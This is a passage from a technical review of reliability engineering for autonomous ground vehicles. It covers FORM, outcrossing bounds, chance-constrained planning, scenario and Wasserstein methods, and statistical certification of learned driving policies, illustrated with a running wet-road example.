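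Cornell's index is flawed because two formulas for the same event can give different answers. An engineer could also measure the margin in metres, as the sensing distance minus the stopping distance, which gives G = 40 − 9.99/μ. This margin is negative for the same values of friction. But a straight-line approximation around the mean friction gives it a mean of 20.0 m and a standard deviation of 3.2 m. The index is then about 6.3, and the failure probability appears to be about two in ten billion instead of nine in ten thousand.

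Hasofer and Lind removed this flaw in 1974 by defining the index as a distance, as *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) explains. The engineer transforms the uncertain quantities into independent standard normal variables, so that the expected conditions lie at the origin and one unit of distance is one standard deviation. The index b is the shortest distance from the origin to the failure boundary. Both formulas for the wet road describe the same boundary, so both give b = 3.125. The nearest point on the boundary, called the design point, is the most likely combination of conditions at which the vehicle fails. The first-order reliability method (FORM) replaces the boundary with a flat one through the design point and estimates the failure probability as Φ(−b).

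### Curved boundaries and several ways to fail

FORM is exact only if the boundary is flat. Suppose the sensing distance also varies from trip to trip, independently of friction, with a normal distribution of mean 40 m and standard deviation 4 m. The vehicle now fails at a point if friction multiplied by sensing distance is less than 9.99 m, so the boundary is curved. The boundary's nearest point to the origin is 2.95 standard deviations away, at a friction of 0.28 and a sensing distance of 35.7 m. FORM therefore gives a failure probability of 0.00156, while numerical integration gives 0.00178. The FORM estimate is about 12% too low because the boundary bends towards the origin, so the flat approximation leaves out some failures.

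Breitung derived a correction for curvature in 1984, which *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) uses to improve on FORM:

P ≈ Φ(−b) ∏ (1 + bκᵢ)^(−1/2)

The κᵢ are the curvatures of the boundary at the design point, positive where the boundary bends away from the origin. In the example the only curvature is −0.071, and the corrected probability is 0.00176, very close to the exact value. Small curvatures matter more when there are many variables. With 30 variables there are 29 curvatures, and if bκ were −0.1 for each, the correction would raise the FORM estimate more than fourfold.

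A boundary can also come close to the origin in several places. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) includes a two-variable problem with a parabolic boundary and two design points, 2.91 and 3.09 standard deviations from the origin. Using only the nearer point gives a failure probability of 0.0018, and using both gives 0.0028, so a search that stopped at the nearer point would miss about a third of the estimated risk.

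### From a point to a whole route

A trip fails if the margin is negative anywhere along it, so the limit-state function for a trip is the smallest margin on the route. The trip is at least as likely to fail as the riskiest point on its route.

Applying FORM directly to the trip gives a failure probability that is far too low. The Karhunen–Loève expansion represents the wet road by about 33 standard normal variables, and the trip fails if their values push friction below 0.25 anywhere on the route. A slippery patch at 300 m and one at 1,700 m correspond to different combinations of these variables, at practically the same distance from the origin. The failure boundary therefore has a design point for every place on the road. FORM uses only one of them and gives about 0.0009, which is the probability of failure at a single place.

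The outcrossing bound avoids this problem by counting the places where the margin passes from positive to negative. A trip that fails somewhere either has a negative margin at the start or starts safely and crosses into failure later. Let N be the number of crossings into failure. Then

P(trip fails) ≤ P(G < 0 at the start) + P(N ≥ 1)

Every trip with a crossing contributes at least one to the total count, so P(N ≥ 1) cannot exceed the average number of crossings, E[N]. This gives

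P(trip fails) ≤ P(G < 0 at the start) + E[N]

The inequality holds for any dependence between points and any distribution of friction. If the margin can jump, as it can at the edge of a steel bridge deck, the count must include jumps into failure.

Stephen Rice, an engineer at Bell Labs, published a formula for E[N] in 1945. To derive it for the wet road, measure how far friction lies below its mean, in standard deviations: Z(x) = (0.5 − μ(x))/0.08. The vehicle enters a failure zone where Z rises through b. Over a short distance d, a field rising with slope z crosses b if it starts less than zd below it, which has probability of about φ(b)zd, where φ is the standard normal density. In a stationary Gaussian field, the slope at a point is independent of the value there. It has mean zero and standard deviation √(−r″(0)), where r(h) is the correlation at distance h. Averaging z over the rising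 slopes, and counting falling ones as zero, gives √(−r″(0))/√(2π). The expected number of crossings per metre is therefore

ν = exp(−b²/2) √(−r″(0)) / (2π)

For the squared-exponential covariance, r″(0) = −1/L², so

ν = exp(−b²/2) / (2πL)

With b = 3.125 and L = 50 m, this is 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ per metre, or about one crossing into failure every 41 km. Over 2 km, the expected number of crossings is 0.048. Adding 0.0009 for the start gives a bound of 0.049 on the probability that a trip fails.

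| How friction varies along the 2 km | Probability that a trip fails |
|---|---|
| One value for the whole road | 0.0009 |
| Correlation length 200 m | at most 0.013 |
| Correlation length 50 m | at most 0.049 |
| Correlation length 10 m | at most 0.24 |
| A new independent value every metre | 0.83 |

The distribution of friction at a single point is the same in every row, so measurements of that distribution alone, however many, would leave the failure probability of a trip uncertain by a factor of about 900.

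### How far to trust the bound

The bound overstates the risk when a trip has several crossings, because it counts each one. The overstatement is small on the wet road. If crossings occur independently, as a Poisson process, the failure probability for L = 50 m is 1 − (1 − 0.0009) exp(−0.048), or 0.048. *Monte Carlo Integration with adaptive variance selection* (2019) also treats failure events as a Poisson process. *Efficient computation of extreme excursion probabilities for dynamical systems* (2020) uses a theorem that, for smooth Gaussian processes, the error of Rice's approximation shrinks faster than exponentially as the failure level becomes more extreme.

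In a vibrating system, a suspension that has just exceeded its limit will often exceed it again on the next bounce, and the bound counts every crossing in such a cluster. Singh and Mourelatos (2010), in *Time-Dependent Reliability Estimation for Dynamic Systems Using a Random Process Approach*, warn that available bounds can be considerably higher than the true value. They instead simulate the system for a few seconds, estimate how its failure rate develops, and extrapolate to hours of use. They report better accuracy than existing methods on a model of one wheel and its share of the car on a random road.

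The formula also depends on how smooth the field is. Kratz (2006), in *Level crossings and other level functionals of stationary Gaussian processes*, gives the proof that the expected number of crossings is finite exactly when r″(0) is finite. For the exponential covariance, r″(0) is not finite, so the number of simulated crossings grows without limit as the grid becomes finer, and the bound is useless, although the failure probability remains below 1. Averaging friction over the length of a tyre's contact with the road restores a finite rate, but that rate depends on the averaging length.

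The rate is also sensitive to errors in the inputs. It is proportional to 1/L, so halving the correlation length doubles it. Lowering the mean friction from 0.50 to 0.48 slightly more than doubles it, because b appears in the exponential. Estimating L carefully therefore helps little if the estimated mean is off by 0.02.

If the statistics change along the road, the expected number of crossings is the integral of a local rate. *The response of grandstands driven by filtered Gaussian white noise processes* (2015) gives the rate for a changing mean, and *Counting of level crossings for inertial random processes* (2023) extends Rice's formula to any Gaussian process. For the road with 1,800 m of newer asphalt and 200 m of worn asphalt, we model each surface as a separate field with L = 50 m. On the worn stretch, b is 1.32. The probability that friction is too low at the start of that stretch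 is 0.093, and the expected number of later crossings on it is 0.27. The newer asphalt adds almost nothing, so the bound for the trip is about 0.36, seven times the bound from a stationary model with the same overall mean and standard deviation.

### Mobility reliability for off-road vehicles

The distinction between a point and a route matters most on soft ground, where a vehicle that gets stuck once has failed its mission. Researchers at the University of Michigan-Dearborn and Oakland University built a series of route planners around this distinction, in an Automotive Research Center project with the US Army and Ford. *R2-RRT* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) defines state mobility reliability as the probability that a vehicle can pass a particular location, and mission mobility reliability as the probability that it can complete a path, given how slope and soil properties depend on one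 another across space. On the wet road with L = 50 m, these would be 0.9991 for a point and at least 0.951 for the trip.

Their planner, R2-RRT*, extends a standard algorithm, RRT* (rapidly-exploring random tree). RRT* picks random points on the map and connects each one to a tree of paths that grows from the starting point. It reconnects nearby branches whenever this shortens a path, and continues until it has a good route to the goal. R2-RRT* adds the reliability requirements, looks for routes whose travel time is robust to uncertainty about the terrain, and smooths the resulting path.

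Checking mission reliability for every candidate branch takes a great deal of computation. In *Efficient Reliability-Based Mission Planning of Off-Road Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2021) reduce this computation by using the outcrossing approach to map the crossing rate, which the planner then uses alongside distance. Expected crossings add up along a path, as distance does, and according to the abstract, the computational complexity is the same as that of planning without uncertainty. A related method, in *Simulation-Based Mission Mobility Reliability Analysis of Off-Road Ground Vehicles*, updates the mission reliability during the drive with data from that vehicle.

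#### Two failure modes

In *Reliable Global Path Planning of Off-road Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, Yin, Li and colleagues count a mission as failed if the vehicle gets stuck or if rough ground shakes it hard enough to damage it or its load. They require the attainable speed to stay above 2 m/s along the whole path and the vertical acceleration to stay at or below 5 m/s², each with a reliability of at least 0.95.

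A detailed physics simulator, PyChrono, can predict both quantities, but reliability analysis needs thousands of runs. Yin and colleagues therefore train surrogate models, which are fast statistical approximations fitted to a limited number of simulations. For attainable speed they use a Gaussian process over slope and soil properties, much like the kriging model in the NATO framework. From its prediction and standard deviation they calculate

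U = |predicted speed − speed limit| / standard deviation

A low U means that the surrogate may have put a case on the wrong side of the failure boundary. The method runs the physics simulation for the case with the lowest U, refits the surrogate and repeats until U is at least 2 for every sampled case. Based on the surrogate's error estimates, the chance of misclassifying any one case is then at most 2.3%. This took 45 simulations beyond the initial 100. Choosing cases by U improves the surrogate where its errors matter most. An error of 1 m/s doesn't matter when the vehicle can reach 10 m/s, but it can change the classification when the vehicle can barely reach 2 m/s.

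Vertical acceleration needs a different surrogate because it depends on the ground the vehicle has just crossed as well as the ground beneath it. In simulations, soil type had a negligible effect, so the model predicts acceleration from recent elevations and accelerations. The researchers trained it on seven simulated paths and tested it on an eighth, which provides limited evidence of its accuracy in rare, violent cases.

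They compared four planners on a 200 by 200 m map, which they had altered to bring out the differences. Slope height and soil properties varied as Gaussian fields with a stated correlation length of 30 m, or about 21 m in the convention used here. They estimated each reliability from 5,000 sampled maps.

| Planner | Path length | Reliability, speed | Reliability, vertical acceleration | Computing time |
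|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRT* with a map of passable ground | 147 m | 0.84 | 0 | 0.15 h |
| Speed requirement only | 225 m | 0.96 | 0.58 | 1.12 h |
| Both requirements | 247 m | 0.99 | 0.98 | 3.37 h |
| Both, after excluding risky ground | 248 m | 0.99 | 0.97 | 2.5 h |

The planner with only a speed requirement avoided a bump where the vehicle was likely to get stuck, but its route crossed a rough valley and had a 42% chance of failing in another way. High reliability for one failure mode therefore doesn't guarantee a safe route. The risks allowed by separate limits also add up, so two reliability requirements of 0.95 allow a total failure probability of up to 0.10. The two planners that used both requirements did better, with total failure probabilities of at most about 0.03 and 0.04.

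With 5,000 samples, the sampling error in an estimated reliability of 0.98 is only about 0.002 either way. Errors in the surrogates and in PyChrono could be much larger. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that PyChrono may be inaccurate, and leave field tests for later work. They also consider the method too slow for real-time planning.

#### Simulating only where the route may go

Many of the simulations used to train a surrogate are wasted if they cover ground the vehicle never goes near. *Efficient Reliability-Based Path Planning of Off-Road Autonomous Ground Vehicles*, by Yin, Hu and colleagues, therefore combines planning and training in a method called ER-RRT*. The method begins with 50 simulations and an optimistic map, which treats a location as passable unless the surrogate predicts with high confidence that it is not. It finds a short path on this map and runs new simulations for cases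 along the path where the surrogate's prediction is uncertain. It then updates the map, removes branches of the search tree that now cross obstacles, and plans again. It stops when every location on the path meets the reliability limit and few of the sampled cases there remain uncertain.

On a 50 by 50 m map, the older method, which trains an accurate surrogate for the entire area before planning, took 469 refinement simulations and 11.10 hours. ER-RRT* took 3 to 166 refinement simulations and 0.16 to 0.73 hours, depending on how many simulations it could run before planning again. Its paths were 58 to 63 m long, compared with 63 m for the older method. When the researchers used average values for slope and soil instead of accounting for their uncertainty, the planner chose a path through ground that the vehicle could not reliably cross.

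The reliability limit of 0.9 in this study applied to each location, not to the whole path. Slope in the model had correlation lengths of about 2 to 5 m, so a 60 m path crosses many separate patches. If it crossed ten independent patches and only just met the limit on each, the vehicle would complete it about 35% of the time. The actual path may well be much safer, but the limit at each location does not guarantee that. Simulating whole paths could give the probability of completing the whole path, but Rice's formula cannot, because the correlation function printed in the paper is exponential.

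### When a neural network drives

The Michigan planners choose a route before departure, using a physics model to predict how the vehicle will behave on it. By contrast, Xu, Pan and Xiao (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Wheeled Mobility*, trained a neural-network policy for rough ground end to end by trial and error, on simulated terrain of increasing difficulty. Wu (2025), in *Towards Off-road Autonomous Driving*, deployed a learned neural-network policy on a high-performance real vehicle.

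With such a policy, whether the vehicle fails at a location depends not only on the soil or friction there but also on the speed and line that the network chose over the preceding seconds, and on what the sensors detected. To evaluate the limit-state function, one must sample a map, run a complete rollout of the policy across it and record the smallest margin. The function has no simple formula, and it can jump when a slight change in the map makes the policy pass a rock on the other side.

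Design points are then hard to find. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* notes that the usual search relies on the margin falling steadily towards the most central failure point. If a policy can pass a hard test and fail an easier one, like most of the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested, a search that moves towards harder conditions can move away from the nearest failure. FORM will then overestimate the index and underestimate the failure probability.

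Surrogates are harder to fit when a system has many inputs. The Michigan speed model has seven terrain inputs, whereas a driving network may receive millions of pixels. Engineers can instead fit a surrogate to a short list of scenario parameters. *Collision-Avoidance Reliability Analysis of Automated Vehicle Based on Adaptive Surrogate Modeling* (Mourelatos et al., 2019) does this for a vehicle with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking, using real data to model traffic conditions. With a neural network, two runs with the same parameters may end differently because of a reflection or shadow that the list omits. The surrogate must then predict a probability of failure for each set of parameters, and estimating that probability takes repeated runs.

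The outcrossing inequality still holds for a learned policy, but Rice's Gaussian formula generally does not, because the policy changes the margin as it drives. Suppose the policy on the wet road recognises nine out of ten dangerously slippery patches in time and slows to 10 m/s, at which a friction of 0.13 is enough. The expected number of crossings into failure falls to about a tenth of its previous value, and the bound for the trip falls from 0.049 to about 0.005. The new bound holds even if all the missed patches occur in the same few showers, because expected counts add regardless of dependence. Engineers cannot get the nine-out-of-ten figure from a friction survey and have to measure it by running the policy. If failures are rare, they need methods such as importance sampling and subset simulation, which concentrate the runs on conditions close to failure.

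## Designing a policy to meet a failure limit

The calculations so far took the vehicle's speed as given and worked out how often it would fail. A designer works in the opposite direction, starting from the failure rate an operator will accept and looking for the best policy that stays within it. If J(π) measures how well a policy π performs, for instance how quickly it completes a trip, the problem is to

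maximise J(π) subject to P(π fails) ≤ ε

The limit on the failure probability is a chance constraint, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper brought into optimisation in the late 1950s. This probability rarely has an exact formula, so most methods replace it with an upper bound that is easier to compute.

### A limit at each point or over the whole trip

A chance constraint can limit the probability of failure at each step or over the whole trip, which is called a joint limit. State and mission mobility reliability differ in the same way. In *Chance-Constrained Information-Theoretic Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Safety Shielding*, Yin, Tsiotras and Berntorp (2024) steer a simulated race car under a limit at each step. In *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees*, Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour (2021) use a joint limit to plan paths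 around obstacles whose positions are uncertain.

Limiting the failure probability at each point can lead to a very different design from limiting it over a whole trip. Suppose the operator of the wet-road vehicle sets a limit of 0.001. If the limit applies to each point, it requires a reliability index of 3.09 and allows a speed of 14.1 m/s, slightly more than the original speed. At that speed, the outcrossing bound on the probability that a trip fails is 0.055, or 55 times the limit.

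For a joint limit of 0.001 with a correlation length of L = 50 m, the designer sets the outcrossing bound equal to the limit and solves for the reliability index b:

Φ(−b) + (2,000 / (2π × 50)) exp(−b²/2) = 0.001

The solution is b ≈ 4.19, so a stop may require a friction coefficient of at most 0.5 − 4.19 × 0.08 ≈ 0.165. The vehicle can meet this limit at speeds up to 11.4 m/s.

The more common method uses the union bound (Boole's inequality), which states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. The designer represents the road as 2,000 points one metre apart and allows each a failure probability of 0.001/2,000. This raises the required index to 4.89 and lowers the speed to 9.2 m/s.

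| How the limit of 0.001 applies | Reliability index | Highest friction demand | Speed | Trip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To each point separately | 3.09 | 0.253 | 14.1 m/s | 142 s |
| To the trip, outcrossing bound, L = 50 m | 4.19 | 0.165 | 11.4 m/s | 176 s |
| To the trip, split over 2,000 points | 4.89 | 0.109 | 9.2 m/s | 217 s |
| To the trip, split over 20,000 points | 5.33 | 0.074 | 7.6 m/s | 263 s |

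Because the union bound ignores correlation, it permits only 9.2 m/s, while the outcrossing bound permits 11.4 m/s. A patch with friction below 0.165 is about 28 m long on average, so the union bound counts it about 28 times, while the outcrossing bound counts it once. A finer grid makes the overcounting worse, but a coarser one can make the result unsafe because it ignores dips between the points. With points 50 m apart, the union bound would permit 11.7 m/s, but the outcrossing bound for the whole road at that speed is 0.0017.

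The permitted speed is much less sensitive to L than the failure probability is. Reducing L from 200 m to 10 m lowers the permitted speed only from 12.3 to 10.3 m/s. The Gaussian tail is a greater concern, and it is even harder to check at this lower speed because, under the model, friction is below 0.165 at only about one point in 72,000.

### Sharing out the risk

The union bound allows any division of the allowance, equal or not, as long as the shares add up to ε. Choosing the division is called risk allocation. It is useful when some parts of a route are more dangerous than others, as on the road with 1,800 m of newer asphalt and 200 m of worn asphalt. A vehicle that drives the whole road at 11.4 m/s has a failure bound of about 1%, almost all of it from the worn stretch. To meet the limit of 0.001 at a single speed, it must slow to 10.0 m/s, and the trip takes 200 seconds.

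If the designer gives each surface half the allowance, the vehicle can drive at 15.1 m/s on the newer asphalt and 9.6 m/s on the worn stretch. The trip then takes 140 seconds, not counting the time needed to slow down. Dividing the allowance in proportion to length instead gives 15.3 and 8.7 m/s and a trip of 141 seconds. The exact division matters little here because the probability of low friction falls so steeply, and nearly all the benefit comes from letting the speed differ between the two surfaces.

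Allocation matters more when a planner assigns risk to constraints that have no effect. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour describe each obstacle by its flat faces. A vehicle avoids the obstacle if it stays on the outer side of at least one face, so the planner needs to respect only one face at each step. A uniform allocation gives every face a share of the risk. They prove that the planner can instead give the obstacle's whole share to the chosen face without losing any feasible path. For a single four-sided obstacle, this makes that face's share four times as large without extra optimisation.

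Some problems allow an exact calculation of the joint probability. Alyassi and Khonji (2023), in *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*, plan highway manoeuvres among human drivers whose next moves are uncertain. If r(s) is the probability of failure in state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, the risk over the rest of the trip is

R(s) = r(s) + (1 − r(s)) Σ T(s, a, s′) R(s′)

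Because of the factor 1 − r(s), later risks count only in runs that have not already failed. If each of 100 independent steps has a 1% chance of failure, the total risk is 63%, whereas the union bound gives 100%. Alyassi and Khonji write the total risk as a linear function of the planner's variables, so a standard integer-programming solver can find the best deterministic plan that meets the limit.

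The formula assumes that the future depends only on the present state and action (the Markov property). Two vehicles may be at the same point on the wet road and travelling at the same speed, but if one has just crossed a slippery patch, it is more likely to encounter low friction ahead. A state that contains only position and speed does not include this difference.

### Planning with disturbances tied to places

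*REVISE* (Rose, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) plans for a vehicle with linear dynamics plus a disturbance that depends on its position and is drawn from a Gaussian random field. If the vehicle returns to a place, it meets the same disturbance, so its earlier motion there helps predict its later motion. The controller therefore uses the whole history of departures from the planned path, not just the current one.

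Correlation enters the constraint through the covariance of the vehicle's position. Suppose wind pushes a drone sideways by a random distance at each of six steps, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If the pushes are independent, they partly cancel, and the sideways error after six steps has a standard deviation of 0.24 m. If the same gust acts at all six steps, the pushes add up and the standard deviation is 0.6 m. To keep the probability of touching a wall after the sixth step at or below 0.001, the planned path must stay at least 3.09 standard deviations from the wall, which is 0.76 m in the independent case and 1.85 m in the correlated one. Correlation therefore increases the risk here, although it made the wet-road trip safer by reducing the number of separate slippery patches.

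In general, the planner evaluates the field's covariance at the places along a provisional path, carries it through the dynamics and subtracts the effect of feedback control. For each wall it then requires

planned position + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) × standard deviation towards the wall ≤ position of the wall

This requirement is convex in the controller's settings, so a solver can handle it efficiently. But the calculation uses the wind along the provisional path, and a vehicle that starts elsewhere meets different wind. REVISE therefore models the wind in two ways for each of a range of possible starting states, and chooses the controller that minimises the worst resulting spread at the destination. It joins many short manoeuvres into a network of routes, and replaces a connection whenever a route through a newly added point reaches a neighbouring point more precisely.

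Rose and colleagues tested REVISE on a simulated drone in a 10 by 10 m area with correlated wind. For 100 destinations, they compared the planned distribution of final positions and velocities with the distribution from 200 simulated flights, using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The median distance was 0.178 for the earlier method and 0.018 for REVISE. In a test with a patch of violent wind in the middle, the median squared error at the goal fell from 13.5 to 0.07 over 20 trials.

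These results show that the plans predict much more accurately where the drone will end up, but Rose and colleagues report no rate of constraint violations, so the results do not show whether the drone met its failure limit. The limits in REVISE also apply at each step and to each constraint, and only the objective accounts for the different starting states. Rose and colleagues expect that accounting for these states in the constraints in the same way would improve safety but take much more computing time.

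### Designing from samples

All these methods need a probability distribution, which engineers usually have to estimate. In an example from Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, a designer treats an estimated mean as exact, and the resulting design violates the true limit whenever the estimate errs in the dangerous direction. This happens half the time, and taking more samples makes the violation smaller but no less likely.

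The designer can correct for this by adding a margin for estimation error. If the mean friction on the wet road came from eleven readings 200 m apart, its standard error would be 0.08/√11, or 0.024. The designer could lower the estimated mean by 1.645 standard errors to be 95% confident of not overstating the true value. For an estimate of 0.5, this reduces the permitted speed from 11.4 to 9.9 m/s. The standard deviation needs a similar margin if it also comes from data.

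#### The scenario approach

The scenario approach does without a formula for the distribution. The designer draws N independent scenarios and finds the best design that succeeds in all of them. In 2008, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved a sharp bound on how often such a design fails in new scenarios. If the problem is convex and has d adjustable variables, and V is the failure probability of the resulting design, then under mild technical conditions

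P(V > ε) ≤ Σᵢ₌₀^(d−1) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. A problem is convex if any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable and the objective has no misleading local optimum. In such a problem, at most d scenarios determine the solution, and removing any of the others would not change it. The remaining scenarios therefore act much like a fresh test.

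If the policy is a single constant speed, d is 1 and the right-hand side reduces to (1 − ε)^N. For 95% confidence in a limit of 0.001, the designer needs 2,995 simulated roads, the same number as in a failure-free test of a finished policy. The permitted speed is the highest at which the vehicle passes on every sampled road. In a typical draw this would be about 10.4 m/s, compared with 11.4 m/s for a designer who knows the distribution.

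The number of scenarios grows with the number of variables, to about 15,700 for ten variables and 117,000 for a hundred. A neural network has thousands or millions of variables, and the theorem does not apply to it because training a network is not a convex problem. Campi, Garatti and Federico Ramponi later extended the theory to non-convex problems, with a bound that depends on how many scenarios determine the solution. For a network, that number may be large and hard to find.

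#### Wasserstein ambiguity sets

A designer may also doubt that the samples represent the conditions in use, and can then require the design to withstand every distribution in a collection called an ambiguity set. A Wasserstein ambiguity set contains every distribution within a chosen distance ρ of the sampled one. Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn showed in 2018 how to solve many design problems over such sets efficiently. For chance constraints, Kuhn, Zhi Chen and Wolfram Wiesemann derived a simple test, which requires the fraction ε of samples closest to failure to have an average distance from failure of at least ρ/ε.

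Dividing by ε makes the method very cautious about rare failures. In the worst 0.1% of wet-road trips, the lowest friction on each trip averages about 0.147. If ρ is 0.0001, which seems a tiny error in a friction coefficient, the required margin is 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1. The vehicle may then use a friction of only 0.047, so it must slow to about 6 m/s. The margin is this large because the ambiguity set includes distributions that leave 999 trips in a thousand unchanged and make the remaining one far more slippery.

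A radius large enough to cover ordinary sampling error can rule out driving altogether. With 10,000 sampled roads, the distance between the sample and the true distribution would typically be about 0.0005, which requires a margin of 0.5. Designers often tune the radius by trial and error instead. A radius chosen this way is a sensible precaution, but it no longer provides a guarantee with a stated confidence.

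### Training a neural network to a limit

The usual way to train a policy under a constraint is to charge it for failures. Lagrangian methods maximise

J(π) − λ (P(π fails) − ε)

where the multiplier λ is the price of risk. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price, which rises when the failure rate in recent rollouts exceeds ε and falls when it is lower. Yinlam Chow, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and colleagues developed reinforcement-learning algorithms of this kind for chance constraints in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2017).

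A low limit leaves few failures from which to adjust the penalty on risk. A policy with a failure probability of exactly one in a thousand gets through a batch of 100 rollouts without failure about 90% of the time, so the penalty falls after most batches and jumps after the rest. Many implementations limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead. This number is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step, so the substitute is safe, but it can be far too strict. On the wet road at 11.4 m/s, with one step per metre, the expected number would be about 0.028, although only one trip in a thousand fails.

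*Reliability-based reinforcement learning under uncertainty* (2020) changes the objective from a deterministic reward to a reliability-based optimisation, and uses a learned model of the dynamics to reduce the data needed. The tests covered two standard problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging a pendulum upright, which are much simpler than driving.

Differentiable predictive control uses a known model of the vehicle. Drgoňa, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Stochastic Parametric Differentiable Predictive Control Policies*, simulate a policy from many starting states with many random disturbances. Every step of the simulation is differentiable, so they can calculate how each network weight affects the outcome and adjust all the weights together. The training loss includes a penalty on the squared size of each constraint violation. The loss does not include the permitted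 failure probability, so a separate calculation is needed to check whether the policy meets it.

For that calculation they use Hoeffding's inequality. If a fraction m of r independent runs succeeds, then with confidence 1 − δ the true probability of success is at least

m − √(ln(2/δ) / (2r))

Drgoňa and colleagues' first example uses r = 33,330 runs and claims a success probability of at least 0.9951 with 99% confidence. That confidence requires δ = 0.01, which gives a margin of 0.0089, so the bound would be only 0.991 even if every run succeeded. They set δ to 0.99 instead, which corresponds to 1% confidence. The runs are also not fully independent, because each of the 3,333 starting states appears with ten different disturbances.

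### Why success in training certifies nothing

A more basic problem is that Drgoňa and colleagues appear to have computed the success rate on the same samples that trained the policy. Hoeffding's inequality and the clean-test bound both require the policy to be fixed before the test samples are drawn. Training breaks this condition because it adjusts the policy to do well on those samples.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a network trains on 3,000 simulated wet roads and memorises where the slippery patches are on each. It slows down at those patches and drives at 14 m/s everywhere else, so it passes all 3,000 training trips. Applying the clean-test formula to those trips would give a failure probability of no more than 0.1%. On new roads the network recognises no patches, so it drives at 14 m/s throughout and fails on nearly 5% of trips.

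The same error can arise without memorisation, when an engineer picks the best of many candidates. Suppose the engineer tests 1,000 unrelated policies on 1,000 trips each, and every policy has a true failure probability of 0.5%. Each policy has only a 0.7% chance of finishing without a failure, but about seven of the thousand can be expected to do so by luck, and the engineer is almost certain to find at least one. Correcting for the choice among 1,000 candidates raises the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after a failure-free test from 0.3% to about 1%. Training a network in effect searches through vastly more candidates, so this correction soon becomes useless, and a certificate has to rest on independent tests of the finished policy.

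### Growing the operating region with the policy

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) build fresh tests into the design process. Their method begins with a small region of starting states in which a simple linear controller is provably safe under a simplified model. It trains a network on scenarios from this region with an evolution strategy, which randomly changes the weights, compares the results and moves the weights in the direction that gave better results.

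Once the network succeeds in all its training scenarios, the method draws new ones. If the network fails in any of them, the method adds those scenarios to the training set, resumes training, and restarts verification. If the network passes, the method enlarges the region slightly in one direction and repeats the process. When it can no longer find a policy that passes, it returns to the last verified policy, stops expanding in that direction, and tries the next direction.

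The verification limit was a failure probability of 1% at 99% confidence, which requires 459 runs without a failure under the clean-test formula. The final region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for a pole on a cart, which has four dimensions, and 224 times as large for a drone, which has twelve. If these multiples measure volume, which the method is designed to maximise, the average increase in length per dimension is about 57% in both cases.

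Policies trained by reinforcement learning did not pass the same verification. In the initial region, a Lagrangian method failed in 2.6% of scenarios with the cart and 48% with the drone. These baselines were not trained on the failures found in verification, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the evolution strategy. It shows, however, that a policy can finish training with a good average reward and still exceed a failure limit by a wide margin.

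Curcio and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the final policy that passes verification. Repeated attempts weaken even that guarantee, because each policy that is too unsafe has up to a 1% chance of passing by luck. If 50 such policies underwent verification, the chance that at least one would pass could approach 40%. A designer can prevent this by dividing the 1% among the attempts or by testing the final policy once more on new scenarios.

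The verified policies also controlled a real cart and a real drone, even in wind from a powerful fan that made the linear controller fail on the drone. For a driving policy, the corresponding region would be a set of speeds, friction levels and traffic situations. The guarantee would apply to scenarios drawn uniformly from that set, but scenarios on the road rarely occur with equal frequency.

### Correcting the policy while it drives

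A designer can leave the policy unchanged and add a filter that corrects its commands. A control barrier function is a measure of safety that is positive or zero in safe states, and the filter allows only commands that keep this measure from falling too fast. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Lee, Han and Chung, 2026) applies this to a car that follows another. Its measure combines the gap to the car in front with the difference in speed.

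The unknown quantity is how hard the car in front will brake. The method collects samples of that car's acceleration and uses conformal prediction, which sorts the samples and takes a value near the extreme end as a bound on the next one. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The filter then calculates the highest acceleration that would be safe if the car in front braked at that bound. If the policy commands a higher acceleration, the filter reduces it to that value. Otherwise, it leaves the command unchanged.

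The ordinary conformal bound is reliable only on average over many possible sets of samples, so a car that uses one fixed set could have an unlucky one. Lee and colleagues therefore chose a more extreme value, which gives a stricter bound. They required 85% confidence that the probability of leaving the safe states within ten steps was at most 20%. In 10,000 simulated trials with 10,000 samples each, 99.97% met the safety criterion with the stricter bound, but only 52% met it with the ordinary one. With the stricter bound, the assumed braking averaged 2.1 m/s². Planning for the hardest possible braking, 8 m/s², would have reduced the permitted acceleration by another 5.9 m/s².

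Ten steps last only a tenth of a second, so the result is of little use for judging a whole trip. The 143-second trip on the wet road contains about 14,300 steps. Meeting a failure limit of 0.001 per trip with the same formula would take more than 10¹⁵ samples. A sharper formula could reduce this to a few hundred million, but only if the samples were independent.

Independence is the less realistic assumption. The simulation independently draws a new acceleration for the car in front every hundredth of a second, so braking and accelerating largely cancel, and the car's speed typically changes by only about 0.07 m/s over a second. A real driver who brakes at 2 m/s² for a second slows by 2 m/s. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not directly cover dependence over time or a change in the distribution.

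## Simulating rare failures of a learned policy

Plain Monte Carlo simulation draws random environments, runs the policy in each and counts the failures. With n independent runs and a true failure probability p, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

√((1 − p) / (np))

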